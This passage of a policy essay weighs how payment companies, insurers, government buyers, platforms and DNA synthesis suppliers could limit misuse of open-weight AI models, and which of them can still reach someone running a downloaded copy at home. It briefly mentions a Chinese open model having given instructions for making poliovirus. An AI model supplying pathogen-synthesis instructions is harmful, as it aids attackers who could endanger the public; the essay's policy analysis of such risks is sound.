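Payment companies once made online shops adopt HTTPS, and they could cut off a business that sells access to an unsafe model. They would have no such power over a model that is free to download, because no payment is involved.

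Insurers have a stronger motive than most companies, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could charge a company more for using a model without published safety tests, though this wouldn't affect criminals, who don't buy liability insurance. To set the price, the insurer would need to know which precautions reduce losses, and there is little experience of that so far.

All four can put pressure on businesses. This matters because businesses can spread an unsafe model to millions of people who would never install one themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 gave up when the popular services refused to help them. A payment company that closed down websites selling easy access to unguarded models would make it harder for those 900 to get help elsewhere.

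### Government buyers

Governments buy so much that a company may follow a standard just to keep them as customers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed using this power against Chinese open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their report, which found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

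They warn that removing the models later would take years, which is a good reason to set conditions early. Their proposal would also reach developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which have little reason to join a voluntary American review.

But the proposal would exclude models because of where they come from, not because their developers ignore a safety standard. Chinese developers would lose the business however thoroughly they tested their models, and American developers would keep it even if they tested nothing, so neither would have a reason to adopt better safety practices. Excluding Chinese models may be justified for other reasons, such as the security risk the chairs describe. A rule that accepted any model with an independent safety assessment would give developers a reason to improve, although Chinese developers might doubt that the US government would apply it fairly.

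Enforcement would depend largely on what contractors declare. A company can run a renamed and modified copy of an open model on its own servers, and an official who sees only the finished product may not recognise the model. Lying to the government is risky, so most contractors would probably comply. Companies without federal contracts could carry on as before unless they ran sensitive infrastructure.

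### What a private copy escapes

Imagine someone who has already downloaded a model and runs it on a computer at home. Few of these gatekeepers can still do anything about it:

| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | Can it still affect this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | The file | No |
| Cloud provider | Computing power | Only if the model is too big for the computer |
| App store | A place to sell an app | No |
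| Payment company | Card payments | Only if the person sells something |
| Insurer | Insurance cover | No |
| Government buyer | Contracts | No |
| Social media platform | An audience | Yes, if the person posts the output |

The last row makes a large difference to marking. Whoever makes a fake at home still has to publish it somewhere, and a platform can examine it then without knowing which model produced it. (A fake sent directly to one victim avoids this check.)

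If the same person uses the model to plan a crime, there is nothing to post. But some crimes require things that a supplier can refuse to provide. On the day Newsom signed SB 1000, California also passed a law on companies that make genetic material to order. They will have to verify their customers and check what they send out, including for research on diseases such as polio and Ebola, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). These checks might stop a person who had followed the Chinese model's instructions for making poliovirus, and they would apply whether such instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. An attacker could still look for a supplier outside California that doesn't check.

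Hackers don't depend on such a supplier. An attacker with a capable model needs little more than an internet connection, so the next obstacle is the security of the hospital or company under attack.
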